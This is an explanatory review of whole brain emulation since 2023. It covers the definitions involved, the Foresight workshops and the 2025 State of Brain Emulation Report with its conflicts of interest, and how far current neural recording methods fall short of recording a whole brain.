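# Brain emulation workshops and state-of-the-field assessments since 2023

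## What brain emulation is and how its parts fit together

Whole brain emulation aims to build a computer model of a brain that produces the same behaviour through the same internal processes. Researchers would build the model from measurements of a real brain, chiefly a map of how its cells connect and recordings of what those cells do. Nobody has managed this for any animal yet, though rough models exist for worms, young zebrafish and fruit flies. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Some of them want a better tool for neuroscience, or a way to test psychiatric and neurological treatments. Others hope that AI with a brain's architecture would be easier to align with human values.

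A neuron is a nerve cell that collects signals through one set of branches and sends its own signal out through another. A spike is the brief electrical pulse that carries that signal. A synapse is the contact point where one neuron passes a signal to the next, and a connectome is a map of the connections between neurons, detailed enough to show single synapses. Such maps are hard to make because many neurons have thousands of partners, often far away, and a human brain has trillions of synapses (Jain and Lichtman, 2026, *From Pixels to Minds*).

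### Emulation and simulation

"Emulation" comes from computing, where an emulator lets one machine run another's programs by imitating how that machine processes data. Sandberg and Bostrom applied the term to brains in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008). They distinguish a simulation, which mimics a system's outward results, from an emulation, which mimics the internal chain of causes that produces those results, at some chosen level of detail. Zanichelli and colleagues keep this distinction and illustrate it with a diary.

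A large language model trained on one person's diary may come to imitate that person's style and opinions convincingly. If asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will most likely invent something plausible, because it has learned the statistics of the text and nothing about the brain that wrote it. An emulation of the diarist would find the memory, or find that there was none. Training the model more on the same diary would not help much, because a diary contains far less information than is needed to determine the state of its author's brain.

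Sandberg and Bostrom also give the distinction a mathematical form. Treat the brain as a system with a state *x*, which an update rule *f* carries from one moment to the next under some input *I*, and from which a second rule *g* produces the output *O*:

*x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)),  *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*))

A model with rules *F* and *G* simulates the brain if, given the same inputs and a similar starting state, it produces the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the brain if *F* is also the same as the brain's rule *f* once the model's states are matched one-to-one with the brain's. This second condition excludes models that produce the right outputs only because *G* was cleverly chosen.

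Taken strictly, the definition is too demanding. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so that tiny differences at the start grow until the model behaves differently from the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a weaker standard, that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. An emulation then only has to do something the original might have done, not exactly what it would have done.

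A model can also draw on a large amount of brain data and still be a simulation. Stanford University announced plans for a "digital twin" of the human brain in November 2026. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the team plans to collect about 14,000 hours of scans from roughly 100 people over five years and train an AI model on them. The scanners track blood flow and magnetic fields from outside the head. They cannot pick out single neurons or map the brain's wiring at the level of synapses, so the twin could predict brain scans very well without containing the mechanism that produces them.

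Usage is looser than these definitions suggest, even among the people who wrote them. Max Schons, who led the 2025 report, told the Allen Institute for *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (2026) that "in a sense, large language models are brain simulators". He wrote in *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay for general readers, that they are not, because their architecture differs from the brain's. The first statement fits the 2025 definition better, since that definition doesn't require a simulation to share the brain's architecture.

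### The 2008 roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap is the baseline that later assessments update. It grew out of a two-day workshop at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in May 2007. A group at Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes emulation research, has been preparing a revised edition. The roadmap divides the work into scanning a brain, translating the scan into a software model, and running the model on a large enough computer.

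The central assumption of brain emulation is that engineers could copy a brain without understanding it. They would need a complete inventory of its parts and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment, but they would not have to know why a piece of cortex is laid out as it is or how the parts together produce intelligence.

Whole brain emulation is feasible only if brains have what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, a level of detail below which the finer events stop mattering to the larger ones. Computers have it, which is why an emulator can work with bits and ignore the electric currents underneath, but turbulent fluids do not. The roadmap lists eleven candidate levels, from abstract information processing down to quantum interactions between molecules. In an informal poll, most workshop participants chose levels four to six. Level four is a network of spiking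 neurons, level five adds the ion channels and currents in each cell's membrane, and level six adds the concentrations of chemicals inside the cell. Almost two decades later, the question of which level is needed is still open. Zanichelli and colleagues call it strictly empirical, and they list hormones, signalling molecules and the brain's non-neuronal cells among the things that may need to be included.

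The role of the living animal has changed since 2008. The pipeline that Sandberg and Bostrom described that year begins with a dead brain under a microscope. A main uncertainty for them was how much of a neuron's function researchers could deduce from the images. Zanichelli and colleagues consider that problem unsolved, and they make recording living brains one of the three core capabilities, alongside mapping and modelling.

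### From a living animal to a running model

Researchers first record neurons in a living animal, using either implanted electrodes, which pick up spikes directly, or microscopes and engineered proteins that glow when a neuron is active. They can also switch chosen neurons on or off with light (optogenetics) and watch how the others respond. This shows which neurons drive which others, whereas passive recording shows only which ones tend to fire together. Researchers use some of the recordings to help set the model's unknown values and hold back the rest to test the resulting model.

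The next step, preservation and imaging, destroys the brain, so researchers have to take any measurements of the living brain beforehand. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, remove it, cut it into slices often just tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Jain and Lichtman compare the slices to frames in a film strip. Some laboratories instead image the top of a solid block, shave off a layer and image again. Few laboratories have both recorded activity and imaged structure in the same animal. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes a preliminary release of one such dataset, which aligns whole-brain activity and structure from a single larval zebrafish.

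Tracing turns the pictures into a map. Software lines up the slices and follows each neuron from one to the next, and people then correct its mistakes, a step known as proofreading. The largest finished map by number of neurons, of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, contains more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections. Januszewski and Jain describe it as the product of a decade-long partnership. Even a perfect map of this kind leaves a lot out, because electron microscopes reveal little about which chemical a neuron releases or which receptors are on the receiving cell, and both help determine how strongly one cell affects another.

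Modelling combines the two kinds of data. Each digital neuron is a formula with adjustable values, such as how quickly the cell recovers after firing. The connectome determines which formulas feed into which, and the recordings help to set the values. Without recordings, modellers have to infer the values from anatomy, and many remain little more than guesses. Schons describes a fruit fly model that a Berkeley group published in 2024. When the researchers fed an artificial sugar signal into the model's taste neurons, the activity that spread through the wiring matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. However, the group had silenced most of the virtual brain to keep it from interfering, and the model did not fly, learn or court.

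In the last step, researchers give the model a body and compare it with the animal. A simulated or robotic body supplies sensory input and carries out the model's commands, so the model's actions affect its next input. The Decoder reported in March 2026 that the start-up Eon Systems had connected a fly brain model, based on the Berkeley work, to a simulated body, though the company had not released the code for that connection. Researchers then check the model's activity against the recordings they held back, and its behaviour against the real animal's. A mismatch means that something is missing from the data or wrong in the model, and researchers use it to decide what to measure next.

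### What counts as a minimal emulation

Since an emulation can be more or less detailed, Zanichelli and colleagues needed a floor. They call it a *minimal brain emulation*, and the report's website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), gives five conditions:

- The model covers approximately all of the brain's neurons.
- An accurate connectome, at the level of synapses, constrains its wiring.
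- It represents the diversity of cell types.
- Its neurons are at least "point neurons", which ignore the cell's shape and treat it as a single spot that adds up its inputs and fires when the total is high enough.
- It runs on the timescale of spikes.

Size alone does not make a simulation an emulation. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University simulated all 86 billion neurons of a human brain on a supercomputer with about 14,000 graphics processors, at 1/120 of natural speed. Their model meets the first condition, but Schons reports that they extrapolated its wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain. Such a scan is far too coarse to show a single cell, so the model falls far short of the second condition.

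The report's threshold for a "whole" brain differs between versions. Zanichelli and colleagues set it at 90% of neurons in the preprint, which they last revised in November 2025. On the website they require 95% of neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. The January 2026 announcement, *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*, gives the same figures as the website, so 95% looks like the current standard. The Berkeley fly model has a little over 127,000 neurons, according to *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025). That is about 91% of the usual figure of 140,000 for a fly brain, so it counts as a whole-brain model only under the older threshold. Even the newer threshold allows a model of a human brain to omit about four billion neurons, roughly sixty times the number in a mouse brain.

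A model can meet all five conditions and still be inaccurate. Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness as a separate quantity, measured by comparing the model's predictions with the living brain. A model with perfect wiring but badly wrong synaptic strengths could qualify as a minimal emulation yet predict almost nothing.

The list also leaves out plasticity, the changes in synapses through which a brain learns, so a model whose connections never change could still qualify. In the guide, Schons uses a stricter standard, which he calls biologically faithful emulation. It adds the growth and pruning of connections, interacting systems of chemical modulation, neurons modeled as several compartments instead of a single point, and a virtual body. He notes that there is no official definition. Models called "emulations" may therefore meet different standards.

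### A generic brain or a particular one

Sandberg and Bostrom's success criteria treat a model of a generic fly brain and a model of one particular fly's brain as different levels of success. A species-generic emulation shows the full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species. An individual emulation has to resemble the original brain more than any other and keep most of that individual's memories and skills. They suggest that someone who knew an animal should be able to recognise its emulation. They also propose a test that would work on a snail or an insect, in which researchers train the animal before scanning it and then check whether the emulation still shows the trained response.

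A model built from one animal's connectome may not reproduce that individual. For mammals, Zanichelli and colleagues favour learning how structure predicts function in small animals, then applying the findings to brains too large to record in full. A mouse model built this way would have one mouse's wiring, but much of the behaviour of its cells and synapses would come from general rules. Whether the model would retain that mouse's memories is unknown.

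Emulations higher on the same scale could do a person's job, have conscious experiences, or count as the same person as the original. Sandberg and Bostrom set these aside as poorly understood, and Zanichelli and colleagues also leave out consciousness and the preservation of personality.

### Five brains

Most of the evidence comes from four laboratory animals, with the human brain as the distant goal. Zanichelli and colleagues give these approximate sizes:

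| Organism | Neurons | Brain volume (mm³) |
|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | 0.002 |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | 0.08 |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | 0.04 |
| Mouse | 70 million | 420–460 |
| Human | 86 billion | 1–1.5 million |

The figure of 140,000 neurons covers only the fly's brain. The map of the male fly has 166,000 because it also includes the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord.

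The jump from fly to mouse is larger than the neuron counts suggest, because microscopes have to image the brain's full volume. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) estimates that a mouse brain has 500 times as many neurons as a fly brain but 10,000 times the volume. This is much of the reason Zanichelli and colleagues want convincing emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons before anyone funds a mouse emulation.

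## The workshops and reviews: who took part and what they produced

The current round of assessments began in May 2023, when the Foresight Institute held a two-day workshop on whole brain emulation outside Oxford. Foresight is a San Francisco non-profit that supports technologies it considers too early-stage or too interdisciplinary for established funders. It held further workshops in Berkeley in 2024 and San Francisco in 2025, and helped fund the *State of Brain Emulation Report*. Carboncopies ran a separate workshop in February 2025 on how to test an emulation.

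### Oxfordshire, May 2023

Sandberg, co-author of the 2008 roadmap, chaired the first workshop with Allison Duettmann, Foresight's chief executive. They held it because many people had recently come to expect an earlier arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Yet Duettmann wrote in the meeting's report, Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), that as far as she knew, nobody had evaluated brain emulation comprehensively since 2008.

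She and Sandberg invited thirty researchers. Many worked on neurons or microscopes, but they also invited Jan Kirchner of OpenAI, the independent writer Gwern Branwen, and Robin Hanson, an economist who had written a book about a society of emulated people.

The talks were short and the speakers disagreed widely. A speaker from the brain-preservation company Nectome thought it might be possible to emulate a particular person's brain, known as uploading, within five years. Zanichelli, then at the University of Parma and later first author of the 2025 report, doubted that anyone could reconstruct a human brain in faithful detail from a static wiring map or from brain implant recordings. Renaud Jolivet, a neuroscientist at Maastricht University, objected that earlier speakers had ignored glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, which he said make up 80% of the cells in the cortex.

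Participants then split into working groups, drew up eight project proposals and voted for the most promising. The top three received $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000 in development money. In order of votes, the proposals were:

| Proposal | Budget | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Compare methods for imaging preserved brains | $5,000–50,000 | 4–6 months |
| Emulate the simplest possible set of neurons, then scale up | $550,000 to just under $1 million | About a year for a proof of concept |
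| Try out brain-computer interfaces for AI alignment | Under $1 million per experiment | Under 6 months for the first round |
| Turn artificial neural networks into realistic virtual tissue, to test scanning methods | $750,000 | 6 months |
| Find the simplest organism or tissue slice worth uploading | About $50,000 | 6 months |
| Low-fidelity upload of a mouse | About $10 million | Not given |
| Damage artificial networks and try to restore their function | Not given | 1–6 months or more |
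| Model the brain with its non-neuronal cells | $3 million for a first attempt | 50 years for a complete model |

The winning group wanted to survey every method for imaging neurons, synapses and membrane proteins in three dimensions, so that funders could decide which ones to develop. Its grant went towards a follow-up workshop to write the survey. Logan Collins of Washington University, who attended, told the Berkeley workshop a year later that he and colleagues had written a preprint comparing whole-brain imaging technologies. This is close to what the group had proposed.

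The second group planned to find the simplest set of neurons that holds a memory, whether in software, a tissue slice or a tiny animal. It would emulate those neurons, check that the memory had survived and repeat this with something more complex. The $2,000 paid for a contributor's time to write a full experimental plan, which the group would use to seek funding for the project itself.

Third place went to a group working on brain-computer interfaces, devices that read signals from a brain or write signals to it. The group treated the choice of experiments as a "multi-armed bandit", the statistical problem of a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown odds. Its method scores each option by how good it could plausibly turn out to be, so options that have rarely been tried still get tested. This meant running many cheap experiments in parallel and then narrowing them down. The $1,000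 paid for a chart of what such interfaces can do now and might do later.

### Berkeley, May 2024

About sixty people came to the second workshop, and at least sixteen of them had been at the first. The scope was wider this time. As Rao (2024) describes in *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop*, Foresight set out four "pathways" to aligned AGI at the start:

- High-fidelity emulation builds a digital brain from a detailed biological map.
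- Low-fidelity emulation trains a model on partial data, such as recordings of neurons and behaviour.
- Brain-computer interfaces, which the workshop grouped with gene editing, would make people more capable.
- "Prosocial" approaches borrow mechanisms such as empathy from neuroscience and build them into AI, without emulating any brain.

After three rounds of talks, participants voted on the approaches and formed groups around them. Each group identified the benefits, risks and bottlenecks of its approach and estimated its cost and duration. Rao warns that the estimates are rough and that not everyone agreed with them. Some may rest on very few opinions. Rao names only three members of the high-fidelity group: Isaak Freeman, Michael Andregg and Zanichelli. Freeman and Zanichelli later co-wrote the 2025 report.

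The workshop's sponsors, the software company AE Studio and the technology developer Protocol Labs, paid for junior researchers to attend and supplied speakers. Two AE Studio staff joined the prosocial group, which proposed to build on a theory of attention that AE Studio was already using in its research. That group gave the lowest cost estimate of the four groups, $1 million. The people estimating the cost of an approach were often the people hoping to carry it out, though this is not improper at a working meeting.

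Foresight also polled participants on the main barrier to emulation research. They could choose lack of funding, lack of neuroscience expertise, lack of paradigms or start-ups to guide the work, two versions of lack of interest, or "other". The scale on the published chart stops at 12 votes, so no answer can have received votes from more than about a fifth of the sixty people present. Apart from "other", no option covered a shortage of experimental data, which *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* identifies as the main barrier. The poll mostly covered reasons so few people work on emulation, so it provides little evidence about what makes emulation hard.

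By then, Foresight was proposing a $20 million programme of fast grants and a grand prize for emulation, and was still seeking donors for it. It also announced a $1 million prize for a low-fidelity emulation of a mouse brain.

### The low-fidelity mouse

The idea behind the mouse prize had come sixth out of eight in Oxfordshire. The original plan was to film a mouse and record the sounds around it throughout its life, then use machine learning to find an artificial neural network that would produce the same behaviour and run it as a virtual twin. At the end, researchers would scan the real mouse's connectome to check the twin against it, and compare how the mouse and the twin handled new tasks. Foresight Institute's *Lo-Fi Mouse Uploads* (2023) names the AI researcher Jacob Cannell and Gwern Branwen among those interested, along with a possible funder.

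Such a twin would be a simulation under Zanichelli and colleagues' definitions, unless its internal workings turned out to match the mouse's. Film of a mouse, like a person's diary, leaves most of the brain's state undetermined.

Supporters of low-fidelity emulation in Berkeley wanted to add recordings from inside the brain. Catalin Mitelut of New York University planned to record rodents' neurons while the animals moved about in the open, then train a model to predict the animals' next actions and neural activity, roughly as a language model learns by predicting the next token, or fragment of text. Patrick Mineault, then at the Montreal AI institute Mila, thought there might already be nearly enough data. He equated a million hours of neural recordings with a trillion tokens of text.

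More recordings would narrow the gap but not close it. The workshop's comparison of the pathways lists lack of data as a risk of the low-fidelity approach, along with the difficulty of covering enough situations for the model to behave correctly in unfamiliar ones. The approach is attractive because researchers could start without solving the structure-to-function problem, which is how to work out what a circuit does from its anatomy.

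Foresight Institute opened the first stage of the prize with an undated call, *Lo-Fi Mouse Emulation Prize*, for proposals to collect data on mice behaving naturally and variedly in a specific environment. The main goal is to predict the animal's next behaviour, and proposals should include neural recordings where these could improve the prediction. Foresight will either publish the selected datasets for entrants to the second stage or use them to judge the models that entrants submit later. The main requirements do not include a connectome scan, which was the final check in the 2023 plan. An entry could therefore do well by predicting behaviour, regardless of how the model works internally. It is unclear whether anyone has won a stage yet.

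### San Francisco, October 2025

The third workshop drew a different group. Foresight Institute's *Neurotechnology Workshop* (2025) describes a "tightly curated" set of sixty scientists, builders, programmers and funders. Brain-implant companies such as Neuralink, Synchron and Paradromics sent people, and many university neuroscientists attended. Only seven of the 29 people on the 2023 list are also on the 2025 list, and Sandberg is not one of them.

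The format was similar, with brief talks, working groups on topics the participants chose, and project proposals that could win Foresight Institute grants. Foresight lists eighteen talk titles, on subjects ranging from brain implants and lab-grown neural tissue to brain simulation ("When and How can we Simulate the Brain?").

Much less about this workshop is public. Discussions took place under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Foresight exempted some talks and put recordings of them online. In one, Ed Boyden of MIT discusses the technological path to whole brain simulation. In another, Andrew Payne of E11 Bio, a non-profit that develops brain-mapping tools, discusses what circuit mapping could achieve in five years. Foresight lists no written report like those that followed the first two workshops, so there is little public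 record of what the working groups proposed or estimated.

The Foresight Institute called the series annual, but the list in its *Workshops*, which runs to the end of September 2026, includes no 2026 edition.

### The roadmap planned for 2024

Participants in Oxfordshire broadly agreed that the 2008 roadmap needed updating. They sketched the new version's goals, audience and chapters, and Foresight aimed to publish it at the 2024 workshop. A group that included Sandberg, Rao and Randal Koene of Carboncopies was still planning the update when that workshop took place.

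The group wanted the roadmap to have chapters on success criteria, validation, and the main approaches and their timelines, with appendices on subjects from scanning technology to AGI safety. They put two people in charge to make sure it got finished, and estimated that it would take a few months. They also worried that a roadmap could harm the field by committing it to one approach while methods were still changing quickly.

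No finished version of the roadmap seems to have appeared, though Carboncopies has continued to work on one. A talk in San Francisco in October 2025 was called "Implementing the WBE Roadmap", so some kind of plan was evidently circulating.

The *State of Brain Emulation Report*, which filled much of the gap, began as an article that Schons and Freeman set out to write in November 2024. Schons recounts on his website that they soon found they lacked evidence for half their claims, because the literature was scattered across hundreds of papers and much of what people knew had only come up in private conversation. Sandberg has called the report the most useful quantitative update to the roadmap he has seen. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a later memo on AI strategy, relies on it as "by far the best source".

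The 2025 report provides the survey of technology that the new roadmap was meant to provide. It has no substantial equivalent of the roadmap's planned material on AGI safety, which was Foresight's reason for revisiting emulation.

### How the 2025 report was made

Schons, Freeman and Zanichelli did the research for the first draft. Philip Shiu and Anton Arkhipov, a neuroscientist at the Allen Institute, guided the work. The five authors posted a preprint in October 2025 and released the final version, with its data and figures, in January 2026. Schons says that the work took more than 3,500 hours and that he and his colleagues spoke to over 50 researchers. The State of Brain Emulation Report's *Contributors* lists 40 expert collaborators but gives the total as 41.

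The main text is 175 pages long and comes with a cost calculator and 24 public datasets containing 2,086 data points. Readers can look up the numbers behind a chart and the papers they came from, which they can't do for the estimates from Berkeley.

Being able to check the numbers matters more than usual here because Zanichelli and colleagues used AI models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to search and summarise the literature, write sections of the first draft and extract data from papers. They state that they reviewed and verified everything the models produced. Data extraction is the riskiest of these uses, since a number copied wrongly can look just as plausible in a chart as the right one.

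Fieldcrest, Foresight and MxSchons GmbH funded the project. Schons owns MxSchons GmbH, which also coordinated the work. Foresight Institute lists a grant for "a comprehensive report on brain emulation at human scale", which must be this report or an early version of it. According to the grant description, the report should be a catalyst for talent and funding, and the authors write in their preface that they hope to attract newcomers. These ties and aims are a reason for caution about the summaries' promise that any new funder "can have outsized impact", though they don't make the data wrong.

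Shiu declares that he owns shares in Eon Systems, the start-up that later connected a fly brain model to a simulated body. Two of the consulted experts, Andregg and Richie Kohman, work there. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend emulating small animals such as the fruit fly first, and suggest that start-ups and focused research organisations may be better suited than university laboratories to large, coordinated projects. There are good scientific reasons for starting small, but a company like Eon would benefit if funders followed this advice.

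The authors acknowledge several gaps. They cover five organisms, omitting bees, ants, rats and monkeys, among others. They offer "only a glimpse" of plasticity and of neuromodulation, the chemical signalling that changes how neurons and circuits respond. They do not discuss in detail which genes and proteins are active in brain cells, and they leave out ethics and social effects entirely. Participants in Oxfordshire had discussed ethical and social questions, including failed uploads, the treatment of virtual laboratory animals and the mistreatment of emulations that might be conscious. The limited coverage of plasticity is a more serious gap than the omission of ethics for judging whether emulation is feasible, because a model that cannot change its connections cannot form lasting memories.

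### How many people and how much money

Zanichelli and colleagues give no method for their estimate of fewer than 500 people and admit that the number is hard to determine. They add that the total is probably below 5,000 even including people in overlapping areas of neuroscience, hardware and software. According to the summary for general readers, everyone who focuses specifically on brain emulation "could fit in a single workshop room". Foresight's workshops had about sixty people, so this description and the 500 figure could differ by a factor of eight.

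*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* puts global funding for "basic neuroscience" at roughly $0.5 billion a year over the past two decades, about 1% of the annual budget of the US National Institutes of Health. It does not explain how it reached this figure. Divided among the 500 people who work directly on emulation, the money would come to $1 million each per year, which is hard to believe when the field's most popular project received $3,000. Divided among 5,000 people, it would come to $100,000 each, which seems closer to the cost of employing a researcher. The figure probably covers a wider set of research programmes, so it is not a reliable estimate of the budget for brain emulation.

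### How independent the assessments are

The field is small, and the workshops and the 2025 report involved many of the same people. Thirteen of the forty named experts behind the report, and four of its five authors, are also listed for at least one of Foresight's three workshops. The forty include Boyden and six members of his MIT laboratory. Boyden pioneered expansion microscopy, in which researchers swell brain tissue so that ordinary light microscopes can resolve its synapses. The report describes this method as one of the most promising ways to map a mammalian brain. That judgement may well be right, but a panel with so many of the method's developers on it was likely to reach it anyway.

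The workshops also favoured enthusiasts, because the Foresight Institute chose whom to invite and a neuroscientist who thinks emulation is a fantasy has little reason to spend two days discussing it. Foresight acknowledges that the broader neuroscience community remains sceptical, which it attributes to past setbacks, funding problems and a perception that emulation is science fiction. In his Berkeley talk, Sandberg urged the community to treat its critics as an "unpaid focus group", which would have been easier if more of them had attended.

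Few of the forecasts come from a formal elicitation, in which an organiser asks each expert the same precise question separately, records a probability or range from each, and publishes the spread of answers. The workshops' votes measured which projects people liked. The Oxfordshire organisers asked participants how likely AGI was within 2, 5, 10 and 20 years, but published no numbers, only that views varied and that many found short timelines plausible. The Berkeley cost estimates came from group discussion, where a confident speaker can sway everyone else's estimate.

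These weaknesses matter a lot for predictions but little for a claim about how many neurons a laboratory has recorded, because anyone can look up the experiment. Freeman, Zanichelli and Shiu took part in both the Berkeley workshop and the 2025 report, so if both contain a forecast that some technique will be ready within a decade, that forecast has weaker support than if two independent groups had made it.

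## Recording brain activity: the shortage of functional data

Modellers need functional data, meaning recordings from living brains, both to set a model's adjustable values, or parameters, and to test the model afterwards. The test requires recordings that weren't used to set the parameters, because a model with enough parameters can match almost any data. Schons estimates that a single digital neuron with a few synapses has hundreds of parameters or more.

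An ideal recording would capture every spike of every neuron for days in a freely behaving animal. No existing method does all of this.

### Electrodes, calcium and voltage

Three methods can follow many single neurons at once. Zanichelli and colleagues give figures that put their current limits at roughly:

| Method | Most neurons at once | Samples per second | Length of recording |
|---|---|---|---|
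| Electrode arrays | A few thousand | 10,000–50,000 | Hours; some implants work for years |
| Calcium imaging | 1 million (mouse cortex) | 1–30 | Hours, repeatable over months |
| Voltage imaging | 25,000–33,000 (larval zebrafish) | 200 or more | Usually minutes |

Electrode arrays can time a spike to within a millisecond. Neuroscientists most often use the Neuropixels probe, a thin needle with hundreds of recording sites along its length. Each probe damages the tissue it passes through and detects only nearby cells, and researchers must then work out which neuron produced which signal. They can cover more of the brain by combining recordings from many animals. The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of 11 laboratories, inserted probes 547 times into 115 mice and reached 267 brain areas, but never recorded all those areas at once.

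Electrodes are also the only way to record single neurons in living people, since the optical methods require genetic engineering. One team recorded 596 neurons in eight surgical patients, at most about 100 at a time, for 10 to 20 minutes each. The brain moves with every heartbeat and breath, which makes it harder to tell the neurons' signals apart.

Calcium imaging is slower but reaches far more cells. Calcium rushes into a neuron when it fires, and an engineered protein glows when it binds that calcium. In one common version of the protein, the glow takes about 150 milliseconds to fade by half, so spikes in quick succession blur together. A newer version fades in about 40 milliseconds. The microscope adds further delay because it usually sweeps a laser from point to point. As the number of neurons grows, it has to spend less time on each one or return to each one less often. A system that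 films a single layer of cells 30 times a second can film a stack of layers only one to five times a second.

Brain tissue also scatters light. Standard two-photon microscopes use infrared light, which penetrates deeper than visible light, and can image 0.6 to 0.8 millimetres into the mouse cortex. Three-photon microscopes reach 1 to 1.3 millimetres, but they are slower and heat the tissue more.

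Voltage imaging uses dyes or proteins whose brightness changes with the voltage across a cell's membrane. It can show single spikes as well as the smaller fluctuations that don't trigger one. The signal is faint, however. A voltage change of 100 millivolts, about the size of a spike, alters the brightness by 2% to 50%, whereas calcium sensors can change by more than 1,000%. The sensor also has to sit in the thin membrane instead of filling the cell, and the outlines of neighbouring neurons overlap. Stronger light would help, but it damages the cells, so most sessions last only minutes. In the mouse cortex, the method has recorded just over 300 neurons at 400 samples a second.

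Most large recordings come from animals that cannot move their heads. Researchers have recorded a million neurons in head-fixed mice, but a microscope light enough for a mouse to carry records only about a thousand. Models fitted to head-fixed recordings are therefore based on a narrow range of behaviour. The recordings also miss most of the brain's chemistry. Researchers have working sensors for about 12 to 15 neuromodulators, including some neuropeptides, but the zebrafish brain contains more than 100 neuropeptides.

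### How much of a brain anyone has recorded

Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that nobody has recorded any animal's whole brain while resolving single neurons and single spikes, even if 90% of the neurons counts as "whole". The closest recordings cover about 80% of the larval zebrafish brain and about half the neurons of the worm *C. elegans*. Both used calcium imaging at one or two samples a second, so neither resolves single spikes.

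The zebrafish figure may be too generous. It is based on a brain of about 100,000 neurons, but *Fish Fire&Wire*, Janelia's project page for a new zebrafish map, gives about 140,000 for a six-day-old larva. On that count, the 70,000 neurons in the best-known recent recording are about half the brain, not the 70–80% that Zanichelli and colleagues estimated. The two totals may not cover the same cells, since the map includes sensory structures outside the brain. Either way, coverage has barely grown since 2013, when a group recorded about 80,000 zebrafish neurons once a second.

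Adult fruit flies have a similar number of neurons but are harder to film. The air-filled tubes that supply the fly's brain with oxygen scatter and distort light. Its cell bodies are also tiny, some only two or three micrometres across. Researchers have surgically removed the tubes and imaged nearly the whole brain at up to 28 samples a second, but too coarsely to tell all the cells apart. They might get around this by filming only the cell bodies, which form a rind around the brain, and then mapping the same fly's wiring to find out which neuron each one belongs to.

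Critics of brain emulation cite the worm more often than any other case. It has only 300 neurons, and biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986, yet nobody has a working emulation. Schons replies that the number of neurons is a poor guide to how hard they are to record. A crawling worm swings its head sideways by nearly twice the head's width every second, and it bends its body into loops that no current algorithm can follow. About half the neurons are outside the head, spread along the body. Many of the neurons don't spike and instead signal through small, graded changes in voltage, which are hard to detect with voltage imaging.

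Accounts differ on how many neurons the best worm recordings capture. Schons says that they capture half the neurons in immobilised worms and less than a third in moving ones. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment that measured about 150 neurons, or half, in freely moving worms. The figures may differ because one counts every neuron detected and the other only those that researchers could identify. The 2023 team pooled recordings from about 60 worms, each recorded for 16 minutes. Pooling assumes that the worms are interchangeable, but as many as 40–50% of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex.

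More recordings would help, but many would be needed. Simeon and colleagues, whose 2024 work the report also reviews, trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict what the neurons would do next. The networks' error fell steadily with more data. If that trend continued, predicting accurately over two minutes, instead of about 14 seconds, would take recordings from about 8,400 worms. Even then, the networks would be simulations rather than emulations.

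No recording published in 2026 seems to have exceeded the coverage figures, but the Janelia Research Campus near Washington is shifting its focus from fruit flies to *Danionella*, a tiny transparent fish, according to NPR's *Is a transparent fish the future of brain science?* (2026). Janelia expects the number of scientists working on the fish to grow from about 10 to 100 or more, and hopes to watch its entire brain at work in real time. *Danionella* stays transparent as an adult, while zebrafish become too opaque for this within a week or two of hatching.

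### The size of the gap

Schons estimates how much data a full recording would need by multiplying the number of neurons by 200 samples a second. That is fast enough to place a spike within five milliseconds. Most neurons fire far less often (energy models of the rodent cortex assume about four spikes a second), but a recording has to sample quickly to catch each spike when it comes. The calculation gives:

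- mouse: 70 million × 200 = 14 billion samples a second
- human: 86 billion × 200 = 17.2 trillion samples a second

Schons says that researchers can now record a million cells about 20 times a second, which gives about 20 million samples a second. By those figures, a full recording of a mouse brain would require 700 times today's data rate, and a full recording of a human brain 860,000 times.

The speed of 20 samples a second looks too high, however. Zanichelli and colleagues, including Schons himself, give 2 a second for the million-neuron mouse recording. This makes the gaps ten times larger, at 7,000 for the mouse and 8.6 million for a human brain recorded with the same equipment. Since that equipment cannot be used on people, the real human gap is larger still. The same arithmetic can be applied to the recordings described above, counting no neuron more than 200 times a second:

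| Brain | Samples needed per second | A leading recording | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 60,000 | 255 (150 neurons, 1.7 Hz) | 235 times |
| Larval zebrafish | 20–28 million | 5–6.6 million (voltage imaging) | 3–6 times |
| Mouse | 14 billion | 2 million (calcium imaging) | 7,000 times |
| Human | 17.2 trillion | 20,000 (100 neurons, electrodes) | 860 million times |

By this measure the zebrafish is closer to a full recording than the worm, though the table overstates the worm's shortfall because the worm's slow, graded signals don't need 200 samples a second. The zebrafish result is also tentative because it rests on data from a single fish and a method still in development.

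Progress is fast, but at recent rates it would take decades to close the mouse gap. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that data acquisition has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s, which would close the gap in about 55 years. The full report gives a faster rate for recordings, a hundredfold increase since 2008, which would shorten this to about 33 years. Neither projection includes physical limits such as the depth that light can reach.

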